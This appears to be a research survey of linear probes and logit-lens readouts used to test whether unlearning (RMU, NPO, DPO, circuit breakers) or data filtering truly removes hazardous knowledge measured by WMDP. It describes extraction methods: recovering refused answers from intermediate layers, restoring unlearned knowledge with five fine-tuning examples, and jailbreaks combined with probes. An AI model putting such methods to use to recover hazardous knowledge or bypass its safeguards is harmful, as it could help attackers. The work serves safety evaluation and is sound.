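# Probes and logit lens readouts of hazardous knowledge in unlearned and data-filtered models

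## Hazardous knowledge, unlearning and data filtering

Large language models learn dangerous knowledge from their training data, including facts about pathogens, chemical weapons and computer attacks. Developers who want a model without that knowledge have two main options. They can train the model on everything and then fine-tune it (train it a little further on chosen data) until it stops giving the answers, which produces an unlearned model. Or they can remove the hazardous documents before training, which produces a filtered model. If one model of each kind took an exam on dangerous biology with four options per question, and both got about 25% right, they would be doing no better than blind guessing, and it would take some other test to tell them apart.

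A low exam score doesn't show whether a model lacks the answers (ignorance) or still holds them in a form that no longer reaches its output (suppression). A filtered model presumably fails because it never learned the answers, but an unlearned model could be in either state. The difference matters most when developers release a model for anyone to download, since users can then retrain it however they like. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) found that filtered models resisted hostile retraining more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training.

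One test is therefore to retrain the model and measure how quickly the knowledge returns. Another, which takes less compute, is to use a readout, which is any method that tries to recover an answer from a model's internal computations instead of from its output. The two most common readouts are the linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activations, and the logit lens, which applies the model's final step to activations from intermediate layers.

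### WMDP and proxy knowledge

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan et al., 2024) tests proxy knowledge, which is less dangerous than the hazardous knowledge it stands in for, because a public test on building weapons would reveal part of the method. The questions in WMDP, short for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, cover precursors, neighbours and components of the hazard. For example, research on making known pathogens more transmissible is a precursor to developing new ones. In chemistry, questions about synthesis range from harmless to alarming, and the benchmark uses those near the boundary. A cyberweapon needs a payload, a trigger and a way of spreading, so questions about those parts stand in for questions about the whole weapon. On the paper's scale of hazard, "mitochondria is the powerhouse of the cell" is at the safe end and a cookbook for smallpox is at the dangerous end. WMDP tests knowledge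 between these extremes, such as laboratory methods for reconstructing viruses.

Academics and technical consultants wrote the benchmark's 3,668 questions at a cost of more than $200,000. Of these, 1,273 are on biology and 1,987 are on cybersecurity (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024, *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*); the rest are on chemistry. Most work on readouts uses the biology part, WMDP-Bio.

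The tester counts whichever of the letters A, B, C and D the model gives the highest probability as its answer, without waiting for it to write one. A model trained to refuse still assigns some probability to each letter, so refusing does not by itself lower the score. A score near 25% means that even the relative probabilities of the four letters carry almost no information about the right answer.

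However, a model with no knowledge of biology could score well above the 25% expected by chance on WMDP-Bio by using cues such as answer length, and a probe might pick up the same cues. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest option scores 46%, so they made two stricter versions of the benchmark. One keeps the 868 questions that three other models could not guess from the options alone. The other has 1,076 questions and scores each answer separately, so that the model never sees the options side by side.

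Li and colleagues argue that a low WMDP score means a model likely lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, while a high score does not prove it dangerous, since it may be unable to combine what it knows. They also report that unlearning on WMDP carried over to a private set of more sensitive questions, which is decent evidence that WMDP is a good proxy for hazardous knowledge. But for an unlearned model, a low score may not mean that the knowledge is missing.

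### Layers, activations and weights

To say where else the knowledge might be, one needs a rough picture of how a language model computes. The model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update and adds it to what it received, so that a running sum travels up the stack. This running sum is the residual stream. Leaving out the way layers also mix in information from earlier tokens, one step looks like this:

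$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + f_\ell(h_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the residual stream as it enters layer $\ell$, and $f_\ell$ is the function that layer computes. After the last layer, an output matrix converts the final vector into a score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. These scores are then converted into probabilities for the next token.

The activations are all the numbers that the model computes while processing a prompt, including the residual stream. Different prompts produce different activations. The weights are the numbers that define each $f_\ell$ and the output matrix. Most of these studies use models with about seven billion weights. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every prompt.

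Whatever a model retains from training must be in its weights. *The Geometry of Ignorance* (Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues, 2026) summarises the usual account of how the model retrieves it, in which parts of each layer work like a lookup table. When a pattern in the residual stream matches a stored key, the layer adds the associated concept to the stream. On this account, a fact can stay in the weights indefinitely without leaving any trace in the activations until a prompt triggers it.

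### What unlearning does

Unlearning starts from a finished model and two collections of text. The forget set covers what the model should lose, such as papers on enhanced pathogens, and the retain set covers what it should keep, such as general biology. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) describes the usual aim as making the forget-set responses less likely while preserving normal behaviour on the retain set. In practice that means fine-tuning the weights to minimise a sum of two terms,

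$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$$

where $\alpha$ sets how much weight preservation gets. Neither term measures whether the knowledge has left the weights. Any change that produces the right behaviour on the two sets will do, and burying an answer may take a much smaller change than deleting it.

Four methods come up again and again in this literature:

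- RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), which Li and colleagues published together with WMDP, fine-tunes a few layers so that hazardous text produces noise in the activations.
- NPO (Negative Preference Optimization) pushes down the probability of the forget-set answers, relative to a frozen copy of the original model.
- DPO (Direct Preference Optimization) trains a model to prefer one response over another, and in refusal training the preferred response is a refusal and the other is the correct answer.
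- Circuit breaking, from Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, trains the activations that harmful text produces to be orthogonal to the original ones, so that they no longer point in the old direction at all.

Łucki and colleagues treat DPO as ordinary safety training and use it as a comparison, while Peleg and colleagues list it among the unlearning methods. For readouts, the label matters less than where in the model a method acts. DPO and NPO train on the model's output, whereas RMU and circuit breaking train on its activations, which readouts measure.

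RMU works well as judged by the exam. Li and colleagues applied it to Zephyr-7B, an open model with seven billion weights, and accuracy on WMDP-Bio fell from 63.7% to 31.2%. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%. However, RMU also unintentionally removed a good deal of the model's knowledge of introductory virology.

### What data filtering does

In data filtering, the developer drops flagged documents from the training data before training a model from scratch on the rest. O'Brien and colleagues, for example, searched every document for listed keywords and, in one version of their pipeline, used a small classifier to decide which of the matching documents to drop. They also trained an otherwise identical model on the unfiltered data, so differences between the two models can be attributed to the missing documents.

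According to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), most frontier laboratories now do some basic data filtering. Unwanted passages often appear in otherwise harmless documents, so a developer who filters whole documents either discards good material or lets some of the bad through. The paper proposes filtering individual tokens instead. *DETER* (2026) combines document filtering with active suppression during pretraining, and reports that the resulting models are harder to teach the missing subject than models with filtering alone or with RMU.

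Łucki and colleagues define the gold standard of unlearning as a model that nobody could distinguish from one retrained without the unwanted data. A filtered model roughly fits that description, so it is the natural baseline for a readout. A probe's score on it shows roughly what to expect from a model that lacks the knowledge. Peleg and colleagues hold that such a baseline is out of reach, because it would take a full training run on data that provably excludes the subject. They instead use questions about invented authors, whom no model can have read about. No keyword list can prove that a subject is absent from the data, but the filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues, with 6.9 billion parameters each, come considerably closer to the ideal than Peleg and colleagues allow.

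### Output, activations and weights

Knowledge can show up in a model's output, in its activations on a given prompt, and in its weights. These mostly agree in an unmodified model but can differ after fine-tuning. Unmodified Zephyr-7B, for example, scored 64.4% on WMDP-Bio when Łucki and colleagues tested its output and 66.2% when they read its layers with the logit lens.

Refusal training can leave knowledge in a model's intermediate activations that is missing from its output. The DPO version of Zephyr-7B scored 27.9% by its output, but when Łucki and colleagues applied the logit lens to its intermediate layers, the best layer scored 48.2%. Choosing the best layer after the fact inflates that score somewhat, but with 1,273 questions the standard error is only a little over one percentage point, so luck does not explain a 20-point gap.

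This also happens in models that nobody has tried to censor. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, put about 1,700 factual questions to three ordinary open models, on such things as who married whom and who wrote which book. To compare output and internals on equal terms, they defined knowledge of a question $q$ as the share of answer pairs that some scoring function $S$ puts in the right order:

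$$K_q = \frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{(a,\tilde a)\in\Omega} \mathbb{1}\left[S(q,a) > S(q,\tilde a)\right]$$

Each pair in $\Omega$ consists of a correct answer $a$ and a plausible wrong one $\tilde a$. The score can come from the model's output probabilities or from a linear probe on its activations. The probe did better on all three models, by a relative 40% on average, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had failed to produce it in 1,000 attempts. The probe's input includes the candidate answer, so it measures something closer to recognition than to recall.

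RMU is an example of unlearning that leaves knowledge in the weights but not in the activations. The RMU version of Zephyr-7B scored 29.9% by its output and 31.8% at the best layer of the logit lens, so by that readout the model had almost no hazardous knowledge. When Łucki and colleagues fine-tuned it on five examples from the forget set, its output score rose to 62.4%, close to its score before unlearning. Ten examples from the retain set raised it nearly as much, to 61.6%. The answers must already have been in the weights, because five short texts could not teach a model to answer about 400 more questions, and the retain set excludes hazardous material by design.

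*LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026) makes the opposite assumption. It traces facts from the training data through the activations to the output, and classes a fact as erased from the weights if it was in the data, the model gets it wrong, and the internal signal is weak. It would probably have classed the RMU model's knowledge as erased, and five examples would have been enough to change that classification.

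Activations can also make a model seem to know something it never learned, because they reflect the prompt as well as the weights. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* blog post describes filtered models that scored near chance on questions about biology papers, but did almost as well as their unfiltered counterpart when the prompt included the paper's abstract. A readout run on those longer prompts could well pick up the answer from the abstract.

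Probes and the logit lens read only a model's activations, the level between its weights and its outputs. These activations depend on the set of prompts used. If the weights hold an answer that those prompts do not activate, no readout of the resulting activations can find it.

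## How probes and the logit lens read a model's layers

A readout starts from a single vector, $h_\ell$. To get it, the researcher runs the model on a question and copies the residual stream at a layer $\ell$ and a position in the prompt, usually the last token before the answer. The vector has 4,096 numbers in a typical model with seven billion weights. Readouts differ in how they turn those numbers into an answer and in what data, if any, the researcher uses to train them.

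### The linear probe and the logit lens

A linear probe multiplies the vector by a matrix and adds a constant for each possible answer:

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(W h_\ell + b)$$

The softmax function turns scores into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the total. For a question with four options, $W$ has four rows, one per letter. The researcher fits $W$ and $b$ to questions with known answers so that the correct letters get high probabilities. The model's own weights stay fixed. At every layer, Li and colleagues trained a probe like this on half of the WMDP questions and tested it on the other half.

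The logit lens needs no training. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced it in *interpreting GPT* (2020), after noticing that the last step of the language model GPT-2 also produces sensible guesses from the vectors of its middle layers. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, derive it by writing the model's final scores in terms of the vector at layer $\ell$:

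$$\text{logits} = W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}\Big(h_\ell + \sum_{k=\ell}^{L} f_k(h_k)\Big)$$

Here $W_U$ is the output matrix, $\mathrm{Norm}$ is the model's final normalisation, which rescales the vector to a standard size, and the sum is everything that the remaining layers add. The logit lens sets that sum to zero:

$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(h_\ell)$$

The logit lens gives the prediction the model would make if it skipped its remaining layers. On WMDP, Łucki and colleagues compare only the scores of the tokens A, B, C and D and take the highest. This uses only four rows of $W_U$, so the lens reduces to a matrix of the same shape as the probe's. *LATENTLENS* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) describes the logit lens as an unsupervised version of linear probing, with the output matrix in place of a learned one.

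The probe and the logit lens can disagree. Suppose the vectors have two numbers instead of 4,096, the correct answer to a question is C, and the vector at one layer is $h = (7, 1)$. The lens first normalises the vector, commonly by dividing it by its root mean square. Here that is $\sqrt{(49+1)/2} = 5$, so the lens uses $(1.4, 0.2)$. The probe uses the original vector, and its constants $b$ are zero.

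| Option | Output matrix row | Lens score | Lens probability | Probe row | Probe score | Probe probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1) | 1.6 | 27% | (0, 0) | 0 | 8% |
| B | (1, 2) | 1.8 | 33% | (0, 1) | 1 | 22% |
| C | (1, 0) | 1.4 | 22% | (0.3, 0) | 2.1 | 67% |
| D | (1, −1) | 1.2 | 18% | (0, −1) | −1 | 3% |

The lens score for B, for instance, is $1 \times 1.4 + 2 \times 0.2 = 1.8$, and the probe score for C is $0.3 \times 7 = 2.1$. B has the highest lens score, but C has the highest probe score. In this invented model, a large first number is associated with answer C, and the probe has learned this from its training questions. But all four rows of the output matrix give the first number the same weight, so changing it from 7 to −7 would lower every lens score by 2.8 and leave the probabilities unchanged.

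### The tuned lens and the trained decoder

Middle layers often represent things differently from the last layer, so the output matrix may not suit them. The tuned lens of Belrose and colleagues adds a learned correction for each layer, consisting of a matrix $A_\ell$ and a constant vector $b_\ell$:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

Training picks the correction that brings the lens's predictions $q_\ell$ as close as possible to the model's own final predictions $p$:

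$$\min_{A_\ell,\, b_\ell}\ \mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q_\ell)\big]$$

The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It does not use the correct answers, and the training text is ordinary text of the kind used in pretraining.

A trained decoder replaces the output matrix altogether. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, start with a copy of the unlearned model's output matrix and retrain it on the vectors of one layer:

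$$\min_{W^{(\ell)}}\ \mathbb{E}_{(q,a)}\Big[-\sum_t \log P_{W^{(\ell)}}\big(a_t \mid h_\ell(q, a_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

Here $q$ is a question, $a$ is the correct answer in words, and $a_t$ is the answer's $t$-th token. The decoder learns to write the answer token by token, with no options to choose from. It is trained on 80% of the questions and tested on the remaining 20%.

With 4,096-dimensional vectors and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the readouts differ enormously in size.

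| Readout | What it learns from | Trained parameters per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | Nothing | 0 |
| Linear probe with four options | Correct letters | 16,388 |
| Tuned lens | The model's own output | About 16.8 million |
| Trained decoder | Correct answers in words | About 131 million |

Half of WMDP-Bio is about 636 questions. A linear probe is the smallest trained readout here, but in 4,096 dimensions it can almost always fit any assignment of answer letters to that many questions, including a random one. Only its score on held-out questions can therefore show whether a layer contains information about the answers.

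A readout with more parameters isn't necessarily more sensitive. Belrose and colleagues found that training a new output matrix for each layer took many more steps than training the tuned lens's correction, and often produced worse predictions. Reisizadeh and colleagues avoid part of this problem by starting from a matrix that already works. They also stop training early, so their decoder may use only a fraction of its capacity.

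### How a trained readout can overstate knowledge

If a probe learns from correct answers, its success may come from what it learned in training instead of from the model. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a test for this using ELMo, an early language model. Their probes had to label each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random label and kept it wherever the word appeared, so that "cat" might always count as a preposition. ELMo cannot have learned these arbitrary pairings, so a probe that gets them right must have memorised them. They call the gap between the two scores the probe's selectivity:

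$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

A linear probe on ELMo scored 97.2% on part-of-speech tagging and 71.2% on the control task, a gap, or selectivity, of 26.0 points. A small neural network with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The network's tagging score is therefore much weaker evidence about ELMo than the linear probe's. Shrinking the network's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 cut its control score to 80.6% and barely lowered its tagging score. Dropout, the most popular way of restraining probes at the time, did not reliably help.

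Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second was more selective, at 31.4 points. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer simply makes it easier to identify the word, which helps a probe memorise.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still recommends control tasks as a baseline, but they don't carry over directly to WMDP. A control task trains a probe on randomly assigned labels, which the probe can reuse at test time only if the same words appear in both the training and the test sentences. WMDP questions do not repeat, so a probe trained on random answer letters for half of the questions would score about 25% on the other half, however large the probe. A bigger danger is a cue that many questions share, such as the correct option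 being the longest.

Shuffling labels only among examples that share a cue tests whether a probe relies on more than that cue. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses this control on probes that predict which of a model's intermediate states will help it recover a correct answer. States from earlier in the chain of reasoning help more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. Shuffling labels among states at the same position preserves the link between position and label. All 50 probes in the main analysis did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones. For WMDP-Bio, one could shuffle the correct letters among questions whose longest option has the same letter. A probe that relied on option length alone would score about the same on the real and shuffled labels.

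That only deals with cues somebody has thought of. Comparing the probe's score with its score on a filtered model also covers the others. Some evidence suggests that comparisons between models depend less on the choice of readout than raw scores do. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), a study of image networks, found that swapping a linear decoder for a much wider one reversed the difference between trained and random networks in only two of 20 cases.

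Selectivity can also be misleading. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that works through prompts. It scored 74.5% on a control task, less than 20 points below its score on the real task. By that measure it was the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper attributes this conflict to the assumption that a high control score can only come from the probe.

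### What it means for activations to contain an answer

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object to the whole idea of preferring weak probes. They define the goal of probing as estimating mutual information, which is how much the activations $R$ reduce one's uncertainty about the answer $T$:

$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R)$$

$H(T)$ is the uncertainty before seeing the activations, and $H(T \mid R)$ is the uncertainty after. A probe's average prediction error, measured as the negative log probability it assigns to the right answer, cannot be lower than $H(T \mid R)$. Each probe therefore gives a lower bound on the mutual information, and a more accurate probe gives a tighter bound. On this view, one should always use the best probe available, however complex, and there is no difference between learning a task and finding the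 information in the activations.

The argument is sound, but its conclusion is too broad to be useful for studying unlearning. As Pimentel and colleagues themselves point out, a model computes its activations from the text, so the activations can't hold more information about the answer than the text does. If different texts always produce different activations, they hold exactly the same amount. The wording of a WMDP biology question and its four options, together with enough knowledge of biology, determines which letter is correct. So any model's activations contain the answer in this sense, even if its weights are random, and a perfect probe would find it by supplying the biology itself. A probe's failure to find the answer therefore can't show that this kind of information is missing.

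In practice, no probe is perfect. When Pimentel and colleagues estimated how much the language model BERT encodes about parts of speech in 11 languages, its activations appeared to hold less information than plain word vectors in six of them. That is mathematically impossible, and they attribute it to the limits of training on finite data. They conclude that researchers should instead measure how easy the information is to extract. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes doing this by measuring how compactly one can describe the labels given the activations, which counts the effort of learning the probe as well as its final accuracy.

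Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, offer a more general definition. It starts from a set $\mathcal{V}$ of permitted predictors, for example all linear probes. The remaining uncertainty is the average error of the best predictor in the set:

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log f[x](y)\big]$$

Usable information is how much that error falls when the predictor gets to see $X$:

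$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$$

In the invented example, guessing blindly among four equally common letters gives a log loss of 2 bits per question. The probe assigned the correct letter a probability of 67%, for a loss of about 0.6 bits, which is 1.4 bits lower than guessing. The logit lens assigned it 22%, for a loss of about 2.2 bits, which is slightly worse than guessing. Linearly usable information is the best possible linear probe's average reduction in loss compared with guessing, taken over many questions.

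Xu and colleagues illustrate the idea with an encrypted message. The message has high mutual information with the sender's plans, because unlimited computing power could decrypt it, but almost no usable information for a reader without the key. Decrypting it creates usable information, even though no computation can create mutual information. A model's layers can similarly turn the words of a question into a form from which a simple readout can get the answer. Using the logit lens, Łucki and colleagues could decode correct answers at layer 19 of the unmodified 32-layer Zephyr-7B.

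A null result from a linear probe means only that a linear predictor trained on the probe's questions could not use whatever information the activations contain. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that a strongly non-linear encoding can hold a great deal of total information but very little that a restricted predictor can use. Attackers who can retrain a model are not limited to linear predictors or to the activations it currently produces.

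### How a readout can miss knowledge

The logit lens misses information that a layer stores in a different form from the final layer. Nostalgebraist gives the example of a model that performs the same computation as GPT-2 but rotates its vectors arbitrarily at every layer. The model would keep all the same information, but the lens would return nonsense.

Milder versions of this happen in real models. Belrose and colleagues found that the logit lens works poorly on several families of models, including GPT-Neo and BLOOM. In more than half of BLOOM's layers, the lens's top prediction was often the last word the model had read. Krojer and colleagues got a similar result with models that process images. The logit lens produced a meaningful description for 24% of image patches, while comparing the patches' vectors with those of words in full sentences produced one for 68%.

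Unlearning could create such a blind spot even at the last layer. Reisizadeh and colleagues consider a direction $v$ along which any movement of the vector adds nearly the same amount to every token's score:

$$W_U v \approx \lambda \mathbf{1}$$

Softmax cancels a constant added to every score, so information along this direction barely affects the output. Under some assumptions about noise, they prove that the information about a sensitive answer that reaches the output is at most $\varepsilon^2$ times the variance of the signal along $v$, where $\varepsilon$ is the largest deviation from a constant. The information in the activations has a lower bound that doesn't depend on the output matrix. So a model's output can reveal nothing about a sensitive answer while its activations still hold it. The first number in the invented example works this way, with $\varepsilon = 0$ for the four letters.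 The logit lens uses the same output matrix, so it misses the information too, but a probe or a trained decoder could recover it. The theorem shows that this kind of suppression is possible, but experiments are needed to find out which unlearning methods produce it.

The tuned lens has a different weakness. It is a poor detector of suppressed knowledge because it is trained to match the model's final output. Suppose an unlearned model gives each letter 25% on every hazardous question. A tuned lens trained on those questions would do best by also giving each letter 25%, so it would learn to discard the right answer even if the vector at layer $\ell$ clearly encoded it. Belrose and colleagues chose this target so that training would not reward the lens for learning more than the model has learned, which protects against overstating the model's knowledge.

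The effect may be weaker in practice, because hazardous questions are rare in the general text researchers usually use to train these lenses. A correction that fits most text might still preserve the answer. Still, the training target clearly matters. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six models long sequences of letters from random processes with known probabilities. They then trained tuned lenses to match those probabilities instead of the models' output. In most cases the lenses came closer to the true probabilities than the models' own final predictions did, so the layers held information that the output did not fully reflect.

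One remedy would be to train the lens on the original model and then apply it to the unlearned one. Belrose and colleagues found that a lens trained on LLaMA 13B worked almost as well on Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from LLaMA, as a lens trained on Vicuna itself. It is doubtful that this would hold after RMU, which, unlike ordinary chat training, deliberately disrupts the activations on hazardous text. Belrose and colleagues also combined the transferred corrections with Vicuna's own output matrix. For an unlearned model, taking both the corrections and the output matrix from the original model would be safer, in case the suppression is in the output matrix.

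### Reading the letter and reading the fact

To answer a WMDP question with C, a model has to recall a fact, match it to one of the options, and connect that option to its letter. A probe trained on answer letters, or a logit lens that compares the scores of A, B, C and D, measures only the end of this process. If unlearning disrupts either of the last two steps, the exam score and both readouts can fall to chance even if the model still stores the fact. Reisizadeh and colleagues similarly argue that a model can fail every multiple-choice question after a change that only disturbs the ranking of a few tokens at one position.

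Reading the fact directly requires a different label and often a different position in the prompt. In *Making LLMs Say What They Think*, Hong, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) train linear probes on simple factual questions to predict the first token of the answer. They take the vector at the last token of the subject's name, where earlier work had found information relevant to recall. For a question about Hailey Bieber's spouse, the right prediction is the first token of "Justin Bieber". Because the questions have no lettered options, answer length and trouble with lettering can't affect the result. However, such a probe can hardly learn to predict a token that never appears among its training answers, so it is better suited to questions whose answers draw on a common set of names than to WMDP, where most answers are distinct phrases.

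A trained decoder avoids this problem by starting from the full output matrix, which already has a working row for every token, but this makes success harder to define. Reisizadeh and colleagues have a language model grade the decoder's answers to WMDP-Bio questions on a scale from 1 to 4, with credit for partial leakage. A decoder trained on hundreds of answers about pathogens could learn the field's vocabulary and earn some of that credit with plausible phrases. Measuring how much would require training the same decoder on a model that never learned the material.

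### Decodable information and information the model uses

A successful probe shows that information is available in the activations, but not that the model uses it. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) showed three models pictures of simple objects and asked yes-or-no questions, such as whether there was a blue sphere. Linear probes on the residual stream recovered almost everything about the scene with near-perfect accuracy, including the colours of background objects that no question had mentioned. Similarly, a probe on WMDP questions might detect a property of the options that the model represents but does not use to judge which option is correct.

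Researchers can test whether a model uses the information a probe decodes by altering that information and measuring the effect on the model's output. Balcells and colleagues overwrote the part of the vector from which their probes had decoded the model's estimate of a process's hidden state. The model predicted the next letter about as well as before when the new values matched the true estimate, but much worse when they were unrelated to it. Belrose and colleagues similarly found that removing the directions that most affected the tuned lens's predictions also tended to have an outsized effect on the model's own output.

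This test is less informative for an unlearned model. If the model still stores an answer that no longer affects its output, changing the stored answer will not change the output, which is also what would happen if the probe had found something irrelevant. It would be better to find the direction in the original model, confirm by intervention that it drives the answers there, and then look for it in the unlearned model. If it is still there, the knowledge has probably survived. If it is gone, the unlearning may have erased the answer or only moved it to another direction.

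## What readouts recover from unlearned models

### Deleted facts and Harry Potter

Researchers first tried the logit lens on models from which they had deleted single facts. Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023), in *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?*, used model-editing methods such as ROME, which change a model's weights directly so that it stops giving a particular answer to a particular question. They then applied the logit lens to the edited model's intermediate layers and collected a set $C_i$ of $B$ candidate answers to each question $i$. An attempt succeeded if the deleted answer $y_i$ was anywhere in the set:

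$$\text{AttackSuccess@}B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[y_i \in C_i]$$

Extraction tests allow several candidate answers because someone looking for a private phone number can try more than one, and because a person who asked a company to delete their address would not want it on a short list. In experiments with the open models GPT-J and Llama-2, lists of 20 candidates contained the deleted answer up to 38% of the time, even though the edited model's output gave that answer a probability of zero.

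Some of the 38% could be luck. If a question asks for a country, a list of 20 likely words will sometimes include the right one even if the model doesn't know it. When Patil and colleagues extended the edit to the intermediate layers, the success rate fell to 2.4%. A model that had never learned the answer might well score higher than that, because the edit specifically pushes down the correct answer.

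The model's output gives better evidence that the facts had survived. Rewording the question recovered the deleted answer 29% of the time, again with 20 attempts. Training against reworded questions helped only when the edit was so aggressive that it damaged other knowledge. Ashuach, Tutek and Belinkov (2024) later proposed in *REVS* to edit a small set of neurons for each piece of sensitive information, and report that this resists extraction better.

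In *Who's Harry Potter?*, Eldan and Russinovich (2023) tried to remove a whole subject from Llama-2-7B-Chat by fine-tuning it on text in which generic content replaced everything specific to the Harry Potter books. The model's Familiarity score, based on GPT-4's judgments of how well it continued passages about Harry Potter's world, fell by 77%. They found that the model still leaked some knowledge, but none that would have required reading the books, and they released it so that others could look for more leaks.

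In one of the tests in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes on the residual stream to answer two-option trivia questions. They also tried contrastive probes, which learn from pairs of contradictory statements without being told which is true. On easy questions, the probes did as well on the unlearned model as on the original.

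However, the unlearned model also did nearly as well as the original when Lynch and colleagues asked it the two-option questions directly, and it did slightly better than the original on questions with short written answers. The probes therefore recovered little knowledge that was missing from the model's answers. The Familiarity score overstated how thorough the unlearning was, because a high score requires the model to write terms from the books, which the fine-tuning had trained it not to do. Lynch and colleagues also had no comparison model trained without text about Harry Potter, so some of the probes' accuracy could come from questions that are easy to guess.

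### The logit lens on WMDP-Bio

Łucki and colleagues made the most useful comparison for hazardous knowledge by testing three altered versions of Zephyr-7B on the same questions. The last column gives the score after fine-tuning on five examples from the forget set.

| Version of Zephyr-7B | Output | Logit lens, best layer | Output after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.4% | 66.2% | – |
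| DPO (refusal training) | 27.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 38.6% | 47.4% |
| RMU | 29.9% | 31.8% | 62.4% |

The three unlearned models have similarly low output scores, but the logit lens recovers very different amounts of knowledge from them. Measured in percentage points above the output score, the lens recovered more than two thirds as much as fine-tuning did from the DPO model, about half as much from the NPO model, and only 6% as much from the RMU model. Fine-tuning restored the most knowledge to the RMU model, even though the lens makes RMU look like the most thorough of the three methods.

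The paper's body text gives 56% for the logit lens on the DPO model, but that number isn't in any of its logit lens tables. The 48.2% reported here comes from the same table as the other scores. The figure is 50.7% when Zephyr's chat format is added to the prompts.

The DPO result is solid because the gap between lens and output is about 20 points with either prompt format. The NPO result is much less solid, because its nine-point gap shrinks to about two with the chat format, where the model scored 32.5% by its output and 34.7% through the lens. On the cybersecurity questions, the best layer of the NPO model scored 29.6%, below its output score of 32.7%. The best layer should score at least as high as the output, since the logit lens at the last layer is the model's output. The mismatch is probably because Łucki and colleagues added an instruction to answer with A, B, C or D to the lens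 prompts, so the two scores come from slightly different prompts. A gap of a few points in either direction therefore means little.

Cybersecurity is a weaker test because the original model scored only 42.6% on it. The DPO model still scored higher through the logit lens (39.2%) than by its output (33.5%).

### Models trained to refuse

The DPO model had learned to refuse, and other evidence also suggests that refusal training leaves a model's internal representations largely intact. In *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025) studied three chat models with two to nine billion weights. They used jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals) to obtain numbers that such models usually decline to give, such as the average IQ of a country or the rate of substance abuse in an occupation. They then gave the model a harmless sentence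 that only mentioned the country or occupation, and trained a linear probe on the resulting activations to predict the number.

The probes worked well for many of these attributes. For a country's average IQ, the correlation between the probe's prediction and the model's answer was above 0.8 in all three models. For occupations, correlations were around 0.7 in the largest model and often around 0.6 in the smaller ones. The probes did worse on political figures and made-up names.

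Shrivastava and Holtzman also trained probes on the chat models' base versions, which don't refuse. Some of these probes worked about as well on the chat models as probes trained on the chat models directly. A probe trained on one model works on another only if both represent the relevant information in roughly the same way, so this is good evidence that refusal training had not changed that representation much.

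However, the probes predict the model's answers, and many of the attributes have no reliable true value. A model's representation of a country presumably reflects the country's wealth and region, and a probe could use these to predict any number that correlates with them. When a jailbreak forces the model to answer, it could likewise be estimating the number rather than recalling a stored one. The paper's check on whether models use the probed information doesn't rule this out. For two attributes of occupations, the probe's predictions had rank correlations above 0.7 with the largest model's pairwise rankings, but a model could also base such rankings on general associations.

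The DPO result on WMDP-Bio is less open to this objection, because many of its questions concern specific technical facts that general associations would not supply. Together, the two studies are strong evidence that a model trained to refuse still has the knowledge, often in a form that a simple readout can recover.

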